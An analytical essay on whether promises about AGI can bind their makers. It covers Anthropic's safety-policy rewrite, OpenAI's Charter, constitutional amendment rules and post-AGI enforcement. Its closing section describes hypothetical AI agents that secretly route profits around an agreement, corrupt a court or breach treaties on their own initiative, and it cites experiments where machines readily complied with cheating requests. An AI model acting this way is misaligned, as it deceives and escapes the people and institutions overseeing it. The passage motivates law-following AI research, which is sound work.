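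The company gave three reasons for the rewrite, and they support different changes. One was that its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave unclear results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This ambiguity is a good reason to redesign the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the company had been handling doubtful cases by adopting the stricter safeguards.

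Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Anyone can check that, but the risk was foreseeable in 2023. Finally, the company argued that no single firm could meet the highest standards, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". But if a safeguard is impossible, the old promise would have required a pause, and it would have mattered most in that situation.

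Anthropic replies that pausing while others continue could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the company would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation hadn't yet arisen when it changed the policy.

### Did the hard promise distort incentives?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argues, in Williams and Freund's summary in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that the company had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. That incentive could give everyone a misleading picture of the risk. The same argument applies to any strict promise with a vague trigger.

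Later events give this some support. The new policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Anthropic defines as doubling the pace of progress. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year, on a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, doubling the pace means they improve 81-fold in a year. On 10 November 2026, the company told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this statement on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

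The company's admission, less than nine months after the rewrite, is what we would expect if Karnofsky's argument is right. But the company made it in a securities filing, where misleading investors can bring legal penalties, and five days after METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. An honest admission also achieves less when the company has to do less in response.

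### Who had relied on the promise?

Critics said Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They also argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaints that people had relied on the policy, but he had seen few specific examples.

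Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. Williams and Freund trace this warning through the earlier versions. In 2023 it applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a rival was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. The text therefore supports Karnofsky's reply better from that version on.

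Karnofsky also grants that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and says the company is responsible for that. If Scanlon is right that promises bind because they deliberately create expectations, a warning in a footnote doesn't cancel an assurance that staff give in person. The people who relied on the promise still couldn't refuse to release the company from it, because the company had made it to the public at large.

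### Justified, opportunistic or both

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a duty that might soon have applied. Under the old policy, once its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the company would have had to show how it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached that threshold. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. The public lost less than this suggests, because the company had already promised a report on sabotage risks for each stronger model, and published one that same day.

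Owens tests for mixed motives by asking whether the discovery would justify release from the promise if the promiser gained nothing. This test is hard to apply to Anthropic because staying at the frontier brings in its revenue and, the company argues, also lets it do safety research and influence other companies.

The company's other conduct is some evidence of good faith. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed nine decisions that cost it money and made AI safer. For example, it had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but withheld them from general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the decisions were costly, but suspects that other considerations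 left the company little choice in several cases. This record makes it less likely that greed alone explains the rewrite, but it doesn't show that the company will make the same choice when the cost is a hundred times larger.

The rewrite seems to have been partly justified and partly opportunistic. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were hard to apply and that other actors weren't following its lead. Those lessons supported a narrower change, in which the company would have kept its promise to pause and an outside body would have decided when competition excused it from pausing. Williams and Freund prefer the rewrite to keeping the old escape clause, because using the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. That objection is fair if Anthropic decides whether it is excused, but much weaker if an outside body does.

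Records from before the rewrite could help settle the question, especially any estimate of what a pause would cost and any narrower draft that the company rejected. Its lobbying is also evidence, because if collective action was the real obstacle, Anthropic should want laws that hold every developer to the commitment it dropped. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself. But a month earlier Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI had criticised a leaked Anthropic draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways than a bill already under discussion and weaker in others.

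### Four more versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. Some of the changes gave outsiders more power. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval.

Other changes are harder to classify. In July Anthropic stopped promising to show completely unredacted risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. It also reworded the threshold for automated research so that it isn't met if AI speeds up research but other things slow it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic says it always intended the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, but the new wording also rules out one way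 of crossing it.

The non-binding goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early. Anthropic had set this goal itself, with "moderate confidence" of reaching it, so meeting it is better evidence of diligence than of willingness to make sacrifices.

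### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a promise that comes closer to covering conduct after AGI. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

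OpenAI's Charter defines AGI, but it doesn't specify whose values the other project must share or who judges whether that project is safe enough. Assisting the project could mean sending a few researchers or handing over every data centre. To decide whether the promise applies, OpenAI would have to estimate the progress of a rival whose best work is secret. The promise also covers only a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI could avoid it by claiming to be equally close.

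Even so, OpenAI presented the promise as a reason to trust the company. In 2023, its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which warns against a future in which a small group holds power. Euronews (2026) reports that the statement leaves out the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside. The blog post *Their principles* treats that promise as gone, and quotes a new one to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and still contained the old promise. OpenAI may have abandoned the promise or simply not repeated it, so a rival deciding whether to rely on it would have to guess.

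There are respectable reasons to change the promise's trigger or the form of assistance, but they don't require OpenAI to abandon it. OpenAI had come to see AGI as a series of steps, so there might never be a clear moment when a rival was close. Altman also wrote that the way to stop AGI from corrupting people was to share it widely so that nobody has "the ring", and combining two leading companies would concentrate it instead. OpenAI could still promise to slow down if a careful rival pulled ahead.

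OpenAI also had more to lose by stepping aside, since investors valued it at more than $500 billion by late 2025 and stepping aside could destroy much of that value. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit. A pattern of convenient edits is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove a motive for any one of them. Knowing whether OpenAI ever checked if a rival had met the trigger, and what it found, would be more informative.

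### A promise with someone on the other side

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in October 2025, in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, about its restructuring. State attorneys general oversee charities, and OpenAI's parent was a charity whose endowment the company puts at about $130 billion. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* quotes Bonta saying he had "secured concessions" to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose. He also predicted the company would prioritise safety.

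OpenAI can't withdraw these concessions just by posting a new statement of principles, because Bonta's office can object. Bonta also represents the public, whereas Microsoft had only its own interests to consider when it gave up its contractual definition of AGI. But an attorney general is an elected official with many other duties, and Bonta's successor may be less interested or easier to persuade.

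Bonta made these remarks when he announced the deal, so they show what he expected, not whether OpenAI has complied. His office is better placed than most outsiders to judge compliance, but it is judging a deal that it negotiated and praised. If the office regularly published findings that listed the changes OpenAI requested and how the office responded, other people could check both OpenAI and the office.

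### Notice, reasons and consent

A company that wants to keep some freedom to revise its promises can still make revision harder to abuse.

| Feature | What it discourages | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Rewriting a promise just before it applies | Announce the change early, or call it a clarification |
| Published reasons | Changes that nobody could defend | Choose the reasons after making the decision |
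| Outside review | Reasons that the evidence doesn't support | Withhold evidence, or choose a friendly reviewer |
| Outside consent | Changes that the outsider thinks unjustified | Pressure or replace the outsider |

Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy as late as the day it takes effect. If it had needed to give six months' notice, the old promise to pause would have lasted until 24 August 2026. The July models, which METR thinks may already have crossed an early-warning threshold, would then have come under the old policy. Notice also gives employees time to object or resign while the promise still holds. But a mistaken promise would last six months longer too, so the company should be free to tighten its safeguards at once and give notice only when it loosens them. The July revisions show that people may disagree about which changes loosen a promise, so an outsider should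 decide.

Anthropic does a good job of publishing its reasons for changing its policy. It keeps old versions online, marks most changes against the previous text and logs them. Its *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on recent changes to the policy. Critics can therefore see where the reasons for version 3.0 support a narrower change than the company made. If OpenAI published a similar record, readers would not have to guess whether its Charter still applied.

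Outside reviewers can check evidence that only the company holds. In METR's review, Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published text, but METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in September. Access like this would help an examiner tell a real discovery from a convenient one, but the company granted it voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

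The company can decide alone unless someone else must consent to the change. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust therefore cannot block a rewrite of the policy, although it can block the choice of an outside reviewer and it chooses some of the directors who vote on a rewrite. Giving the Trust a veto over any loosening would take only a small change to the text. Had it held that veto in February, Anthropic would have had to persuade the trustees that no narrower revision would work.

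If a promise were written into law, a legislature would hold the power to amend it. Several governments already require AI companies to publish safety frameworks, but a company can meet that duty with a separate, weaker document. Calvin accuses Anthropic of doing this with a compliance framework that he says has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally. Amodei defends both the framework and version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility.

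## Constitutional amendment rules: thresholds, delays and unamendable clauses

Anthropic can loosen its safety policy without outside consent, but a government that wants to change its country's constitution usually needs votes from people it doesn't control. Constitutions are also the longest record of people trying to bind successors who would know more than they did. Their drafters wanted to stop later rulers from seizing power, but they also expected to make mistakes that later rulers would need to fix. The constitutional scholar Richard Albert observes that amendment rules therefore reflect both faith in political actors and distrust of them.

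### Who may propose a change

Whoever controls which amendments are proposed can block a change by not proposing it. Legislators, for example, seldom propose limits on themselves. George Tsebelis's *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* (2025) describes how citizens of Nevada got around this by proposing a twelve-year limit on legislators' terms and approving it in two successive elections. Letting citizens propose amendments also allows a majority to impose changes on a minority. In Switzerland, anyone who gathers 100,000 signatures can put an amendment to a national vote, and voters used this process to ban the building of minarets.

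If an AI company promises a tenth of its profits to displaced workers, and only the company can propose amendments, the promise will probably be corrected only in the company's favour. The workers should be able to propose changes too, such as a wider definition of profit.

### Supermajorities

In this invented example, nine trustees vote on every change to the company's promise. Each independently has a 70% chance of voting yes if the change is justified and a 30% chance if it is opportunistic. The last column shows the results if the company controls three of the nine, who always vote yes.

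| Votes needed | Justified changes approved | Opportunistic changes approved | Opportunistic changes approved if the company controls three trustees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 3% | 26% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% | 7% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | Almost none | Almost none |

If all nine trustees are independent, requiring a sixth vote blocks about three-quarters of the opportunistic changes that would otherwise pass and about a fifth of the justified ones. Requiring a seventh blocks many more justified changes but few additional opportunistic ones. If the company controls three trustees, however, requiring the seventh vote is well worthwhile because it cuts the share of opportunistic changes that pass from 26% to 7%. Justified changes still pass 74% of the time, because the company's trustees vote for those too.

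In Hungary, one party won enough seats to meet the amendment threshold alone. Amending the constitution required a two-thirds vote in parliament, so several parties normally had to agree. In 2010 Fidesz won 53% of the vote, which the electoral system turned into more than two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz repealed a rule that required a four-fifths vote to make a new constitution, then adopted a new constitution in 2011. When the Constitutional Court struck down some of its later changes, Fidesz wrote them into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the substance of amendments.

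The same voting threshold can give very different protection in different countries. ConstitutionNet's *Requirements for Constitutional Amendments* notes that a two-thirds vote of the legislature is a high barrier in the United States and a low one in South Africa, because the two countries have different parties and electoral systems.

### A second vote after an election

Some constitutions require two votes on an amendment, with an election in between. This stops a government from using a brief majority or a moment of panic to change the constitution, because voters can remove it before the second vote. In the meantime, any mistake in the existing rule stays in force.

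In 1965 a Belgian coalition approved a plan to ease tension between Dutch and French speakers, then lost its supermajority in the next election. Parliament passed the reform only in December 1970, after the government spent two years winning over the opposition. The delay was long, but the reform had wider support, which matters for a settlement between two language groups.

Politicians also find ways around the wait. Before elections, Luxembourg's parliament routinely announced that it might revise the constitution, often naming many articles at once, so that the next parliament was free to amend almost anything. After 2010, Belgium's parliament exempted a list of reforms from the intervening election. In Greece the rule has a different weakness. Contiades and Fotiadou explain in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability* (2016) that the election lengthens the process without giving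 voters much say, because Greeks vote for the party they generally prefer and pay little attention to proposed amendments.

A delay is a much weaker safeguard if the same people vote each time. Costa Rica's legislature reads a proposal three times at six-day intervals before deciding whether to consider it. This may catch careless drafting, but it won't restrain a determined majority. A deadline can also help someone block a change. Guyana's legislature unanimously approved a ban on discrimination based on sexual orientation, but the president refused to sign it under pressure from Christian groups, and it lapsed when the six months allowed for amendments ran out.

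### Ratification by other bodies

An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. Australia requires a national majority in a referendum and a majority in at least four of its six states. Rules like these stop a national majority from changing the constitution at the expense of particular regions, but they also let a small group block the correction of a mistake.

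Five proposed amendments to Australia's constitution have won the national vote but failed because they didn't win a majority of the states. One of them, in 1977, had the support of 62% of voters but won only three of the six states. The three smallest states hold about 20% of Australia's population, so Tsebelis calculates that roughly 10% of Australians could block an amendment that everyone else supported. Similarly, if amending a promise required the consent of several rival countries, a small minority could block a change that everyone else wanted.

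### Regular votes on starting again

Some mistakes survive because nobody in office wants to raise them. Michigan's 1850 constitution required a vote every 16 years on whether to call a convention to revise the whole document. This falls between Jefferson's proposal that every constitution expire after 19 years and Madison's preference for treating silence as consent, because the question comes up automatically but the old rules continue unless voters decide otherwise.

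The rule for counting votes mattered as much as the schedule. Approval required a majority of everyone who voted in the election, so leaving the question blank was in effect a no vote. Proposals for a convention repeatedly failed even though most people who answered the question said yes. Michigan ended up with a constitution that a local research group compared to a patchwork quilt, because it was easier to pass dozens of small amendments than to revise the whole document. Voters changed the counting rule in 1960 and approved a convention the next year by 23,421 votes, which would not have been enough under the old rule.

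### Different thresholds for different clauses

Chile's constitution requires three-fifths of each house to change most articles and two-thirds to change certain chapters. Tiers like this make details easy to correct while protecting the core of the bargain. But someone has to decide which tier a change belongs to, and people will try to change the effect of a protected clause by amending a less protected one.

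An Israeli law on Jerusalem shows how this can happen. One article bars the transfer of authority over the city to a foreign body, and the next requires 80 of the 120 members of parliament to approve any change to that bar. But 61 members can change the second article, so they could delete the 80-vote requirement and then lift the bar. Fidesz did much the same when it used its two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths rule.

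People can also raise a threshold to block a change they expect to pass. In August 2023 Ohio's legislature asked voters to raise the majority needed for citizens' amendments from 50% to 60%, a change that itself needed only 50%. An amendment protecting abortion rights was due on the ballot that November. Voters rejected the higher threshold by 57% to 43%, and the abortion amendment then passed with 57%, short of the proposed 60%. Drafters should make the amendment rule at least as hard to change as the terms it protects, and should apply any new threshold only to proposals made after it takes effect.

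### Measuring how hard amendment is

Lutz's *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994) is the best-known attempt to measure the effects of these rules. Lutz collected every amendment to the constitutions of the 50 American states since 1776 and checked the patterns he found against 32 national constitutions. He found that a constitution's length, the difficulty of amending it and its rate of amendment are closely linked. Longer constitutions tend to need more amendments because they contain more details that go out of date, and harder procedures allow fewer.

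Pew Research Center's *Hardest and easiest national constitutions to amend* applies a scoring system based on his work to 106 democracies. The United States scores 5.10, Switzerland 4.75, Japan 3.10 and Sweden 0.75. The scores describe the written procedure and don't always match how often countries amend their constitutions. Switzerland amends its constitution often, while Japan, despite its lower score, went the first 75 years of its 1947 constitution without an amendment.

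Ginsburg and Melton studied 790 past and present constitutions in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) and found that formal amendment rules had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. Amendment culture, their term for shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, was a better predictor. In Britain, an extreme case, Parliament can alter constitutional rules by an ordinary majority, but politicians have often held back.

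They had no surveys of those attitudes, so they used the rate at which each country had amended its previous constitution, and gave countries on their first constitution a zero. One odd result, which *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out, is that the measure of American amendment culture depends on the Articles of Confederation, which the country replaced in the 1780s without ever amending them. A country's past rate of amendment may also reflect its past rules, its parties or the number of crises it faced. Contiades and Fotiadou add that culture and amendment influence each other, so a correlation between them can't show which causes the other.

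Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, found that countries with stricter amendment rules amend their constitutions less, once dictatorships, which can ignore the rules, are excluded. He scored 94 democracies by adding up the majorities an amendment needs. Greece, for example, requires three-fifths of one parliament and half of the next, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher had amendment rates about a third of a standard deviation lower on average.

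The effect is real but modest. In the simplest version of Tsebelis's analysis, it implies that the rules account for only about 11% of the variation between countries. He argues that we should expect this, because hard procedures prevent change, but countries with easy procedures may amend their constitutions constantly or hardly ever. The pattern was clearer for important amendments than for trivial ones.

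### Do flexible constitutions last longer?

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, reports that only half of national constitutions last more than 19 years, which is also the age at which Jefferson thought constitutions should expire. According to The Local, only 14 of the roughly 900 national constitutions ever adopted had reached the age of 100 when Norway's turned 200 in 2014.

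*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier paper from the same project, explains the method. It covers all 792 constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. The paper counts a change as an amendment if it followed the constitution's own procedure and as a replacement if it didn't. It estimates how easy each procedure made it to amend the constitution, then compares lifespans, controlling for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions.

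In that draft, a constitution that was one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Constitutions also lasted longer if courts could interpret them, which gives a country another way to adapt an old text.

A leader who wants more power than the constitution allows can either amend it or discard it, and will discard it if amending is too hard. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, threw out a three-year-old constitution that would have barred his re-election. More recently, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their term limits amended, and those constitutions survived.

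But the president stayed in office in both situations. A study of how long constitutions last counts the second as a success, even though the term limit failed in both. A promise to share power can likewise survive for fifty years on paper because its maker keeps rewriting it. Mexico is a better model for anyone relying on a promise. Its 1917 constitution limits presidents to one term, and Elkins and colleagues note that no president had broken that limit.

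There are other reasons not to read 70% and 13% as forecasts. Nobody assigned amendment rules to countries at random. Countries whose political parties trust one another may choose easy procedures, and would have had stable constitutions anyway. Two of the three authors later described flaws in how they had measured flexibility. They also found that the formal rules barely affect how often people amend a constitution. If that is right, it is hard to see how easier rules could prolong a constitution's life so much.

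The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that very hard amendment procedures block change and sometimes lead powerful leaders to abandon the constitution. Easy procedures leave its protection largely to habit and restraint. A new promise about AGI has no such habits behind it, so its drafters can't count on the restraint that has protected Britain's constitutional rules.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

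Some constitutions have unamendable clauses, which forbid certain changes altogether. ConstitutionNet's *Limitations to constitutional amendments* explains that these clauses may protect human rights, minorities, religion or the settlement of a bitter dispute, and warns that even strong popular support might not be enough to change them. Yaniv Roznai, a legal scholar, examined 742 constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2015 and found unamendable clauses in 17% of those from before 1945, 27% of those from 1945 to 1988 and more than half of those since.

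Roznai (2014) points out that most unamendable clauses don't forbid their own repeal. A legislature can therefore repeal the clause with one amendment and make the forbidden change with the next, as with the Israeli law on Jerusalem.

#### Germany

In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws that departed from the constitution. The government had already arrested Communist members or driven them into hiding, and the measure passed with the two-thirds majority required for constitutional amendments. After the war, the drafters of the Basic Law, West Germany's new constitution, decided that a supermajority wasn't enough protection. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' role in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which cover human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

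Article 79(3) mostly protects broad principles, so courts can adapt it as circumstances change, but this means a great deal depends on the judges. In 1970 the Constitutional Court considered an amendment that let the security services tap people's phones without ever telling them, and replaced review by a court with review by a body that parliament appointed. Five judges thought the amendment was compatible with human dignity and the rule of law, and three did not.

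The ban on abolishing the states differs from the protection of human dignity because people might well learn that a federal system works badly, but they are unlikely to discover that human dignity was a mistake. Article 146 of the Basic Law does provide one way to escape the ban, by letting the German people adopt a new constitution.

#### India

India's Supreme Court has ruled that parts of the constitution can't be amended, although the text contains no unamendable clause. After independence, parliament repeatedly amended the constitution to protect land redistribution laws, which courts kept striking down. In 1967 the court ruled that parliament couldn't use amendments to take away fundamental rights. Indira Gandhi's government won a large majority after campaigning against the court's power and passed amendments to reverse the ruling. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973),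 the court gave up its 1967 position but held, by seven votes to six, that no amendment may destroy the constitution's "basic structure", and left later judges to decide what that includes.

The Supreme Court soon used the doctrine to stop a serious abuse. In 1975 a court found Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice and annulled her election. While many opposition leaders were in jail, Parliament passed an amendment that barred the courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment, though it upheld her election on other grounds.

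In 2015 the court used the same doctrine to protect its own power. Parliament had voted almost unanimously to give politicians and outsiders a say in choosing senior judges, whom other judges had largely chosen until then. The court ruled that this violated the basic structure. It may have been right that the change threatened judicial independence, but it was ruling on its own power, and no amendment could overrule it.

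In 2019, Slovakia's Constitutional Court struck down a constitutional amendment, ruling that it violated the core of the constitution. The next year, parliament took away the court's power to review amendments, with 91 votes, one more than it needed.

#### Honduras

Honduras's 1982 constitution banned presidents from ever serving again and made the ban unamendable. Officials who proposed changing it would lose their posts at once. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a non-binding poll on whether to hold a vote that November. The November vote would decide whether to call a convention to write a new constitution. His opponents said he wanted to stay in power, which he denied. Courts ordered him to stop. When he went ahead, soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica, although the constitution forbade expelling citizens.

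A rule against proposing a change to it punishes people who think the rule is a mistake along with those who want to seize power. Honduras's rule also left its citizens with no lawful way to settle whether to change it, which made the 2009 crisis worse.

The ban on re-election ended six years later without an amendment. In 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the five judges who ruled on constitutional questions. Hernández became president in 2014, and in 2015 the new judges held that the ban didn't apply because it violated rights such as free expression and political participation. He won a second term in a disputed election in 2017. The clause had blocked open debate about re-election, but it didn't stop a president with friendly judges from running again.

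#### The United States

Article V of the US Constitution originally protected three rules from amendment. Until 1808, no amendment could change the clause that kept Congress from banning the import of slaves or the clause that made Congress divide direct taxes among the states by population. The third rule, which still applies, is that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. In 1787, states in the Deep South made protection of the slave trade a condition of their agreement, and small states did the same with equal votes in the Senate.

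The slave-trade clause shows how much harm an unamendable rule can do even if its protection expires. South Carolina reopened its trade in 1803, and slave ships brought in tens of thousands of people before the ban took effect. Congress tried to go further in March 1861, when it approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant. People who expect to lose a moral argument have the most reason to want an unamendable clause, so drafters should be suspicious of anyone who insists on one.

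The rule that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent still applies. California has about 39 million people and Wyoming fewer than 600,000, but each elects two senators, and Wyoming has no reason to agree to a smaller share. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no rule in the US Constitution is unamendable, and since Article V doesn't protect itself from amendment, Americans might try to remove the consent rule first and then change the Senate. Whether that would succeed is partly a political question. *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* finds that legally doubtful amendments have been normal in American history, and that their success doesn't depend mainly on following the written procedure.

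### Ulysses and the people he ties up

Defenders of constitutional limits often compare them to the ropes that held Ulysses. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. On this view, citizens who ban torture in calm times protect themselves from what they might want in a panic. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) analyses this kind of self-binding.

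Elster came to doubt that constitutions resemble Ulysses tying himself to the mast. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that framers mostly want to bind other people, such as their opponents and later generations. Framers also tend to write constitutions during wars, revolutions and other crises, so they may be acting on the very passions a constitution is meant to restrain.

Stephen Holmes, in *Passions and Constraint* (1995), defends binding rules on the grounds that some create powers that wouldn't exist without them, as the rules of chess make checkmate possible. People can't decide anything together until they have rules about who votes and how to count votes. A generation that inherits such rules can spend its time on other problems. This is a good argument for fixing procedures, but a weaker one for fixing results. The two can overlap, however, because the states' equal votes in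 the Senate are part of a procedure that determines who wins.

Jeremy Waldron objects in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that most constitutional disputes aren't about weakness of will. People who hand over their car keys before drinking know that they will later want to drive and that they will be wrong. Waldron contrasts them with a woman torn between religious faith and doubt. She settles on faith, locks up her books by sceptics and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Years later she has reconsidered and asks for it back. If the friend refuses, he is taking one side of her argument with herself, not protecting her from temptation. A constitution is even harder to justify, because the people it binds may never have agreed with the people who wrote it. Judges disagree too, and they settle the matter by voting, as the Indian judges did by seven to six.

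Waldron distinguishes opportunistic exit from justified exit. This distinction suggests that people should bind themselves against temptations they can already describe, but leave themselves free to be persuaded. After AGI, the two kinds of exit will be harder to tell apart, because leaders who want a reason to exit will be able to get persuasive arguments from AI systems.

His objection about binding other people applies more strongly to a deal between two governments to divide future resources than to a company's promise of part of its own profits. Most of the people who will live under the governments' deal will have had no part in making it, whereas the company mostly binds itself, and investors can decide whether to buy its shares.

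### What carries over to promises about AGI

Elkins and colleagues note that a constitution, unlike a contract, has no outside enforcer. When leaders obey one, they do so because they expect citizens, officials or rival politicians to resist together if they violate it. A written text helps because it gives everyone the same definition of a violation, so each person has more reason to expect that others will resist too.

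An AI company under an effective government is in some ways easier to bind than a president, since courts can order it to pay. A state with a decisive strategic advantage is harder to bind because it may face no opposition party that could win the next election, no independent judges and no rival strong enough to object. Requiring a nine-tenths majority to amend its promise would not constrain it if it chose all the voters. The threshold matters less than whether people who don't depend on the promiser hold enough votes to block a change.

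The delays would need to change as well. If AI made research run at ten times its usual pace, a four-year wait between two votes would span 40 years' worth of discoveries. Drafters could shorten the wait to a few months, but the delay in Belgium worked because the government had to win over new people at the second vote. A short delay would therefore also require new voters, for example by replacing half of a promise's trustees between the votes. Changes that bind the promiser more tightly could take effect after one vote, since the promiser is less able to abuse them.

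The lifespans of past constitutions are a poor guide to how much harm a broken promise about AGI could do. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions by 2006, and it could write a new one each time the last one ended. If the winner of a race to AGI tears up a promise to share power, there may be no second attempt. This is a stronger reason for rigid terms than the historical record provides, but it also makes any mistakes those terms lock in more harmful.

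If anything in such a promise should be unamendable, the best candidates are the terms that let people correct the rest. Two countries might agree that no amendment can take away either one's vote on later amendments, and that this rule can't be amended either. They should guarantee each country a vote rather than a fixed share of the votes, which would leave room to add other countries later, or AI systems if people come to think that they deserve a say. The US Constitution guarantees each state an equal share of Senate votes, so Wyoming can insist on having as many senators as California however much their populations change.

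## Enforcing a promise after AGI

A guaranteed vote on amendments is worth little if the stronger country can ignore the result. As Forethought points out, no higher authority can enforce deals between great powers, and sanctions or a bad reputation matter little to a state that gains a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. Enforcement therefore has to be in place before one side gains such an advantage, and keep working afterwards without that side's cooperation.

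### Agents that would break the law for their owners

States and companies act through people, who help keep them to their promises. An official may refuse an illegal order or leak it to a journalist. An AI agent built solely to advance its owner's interests would do neither. O'Keefe argued in 2022 that such agents weaken every promise about conduct after AGI, because others can't rely on a promise if the promiser's agents may work around it.

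In O'Keefe's example, two AI companies consider sharing their profits and adopting common safety measures, so that neither has to race. One company might tell its AI agent to maximise the company's share value. The agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and posts cheques straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so the other company couldn't claim a share of it. The agent might also corrupt the court that heard the claim. If the companies foresee this, they probably won't sign the agreement.

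*Treaty-Following AI* describes a similar problem for states that mean to keep their word. An AI agent might breach a treaty without orders because the breach would help its government, and other states would struggle to tell this from a deliberate violation. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers build agents that are loyal to their owners only within the law. Developers wouldn't have to translate statutes into code, because models can already read laws and reason about them. The law would also place duties directly on the agents. These duties matter most in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. The idea has a precedent in the law on human agents, who remain accountable for their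 own violations when they act for someone else (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025).

Under O'Keefe's remedy, all of the two companies' advanced agents would follow the law and treat the profit-sharing agreement as binding on them. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check this. In a dispute, each company could use only AI that the other could also use. Any ambiguity would count in favour of tighter limits on the agents. The last rule closes loopholes but also makes a badly drafted limit harder to escape.

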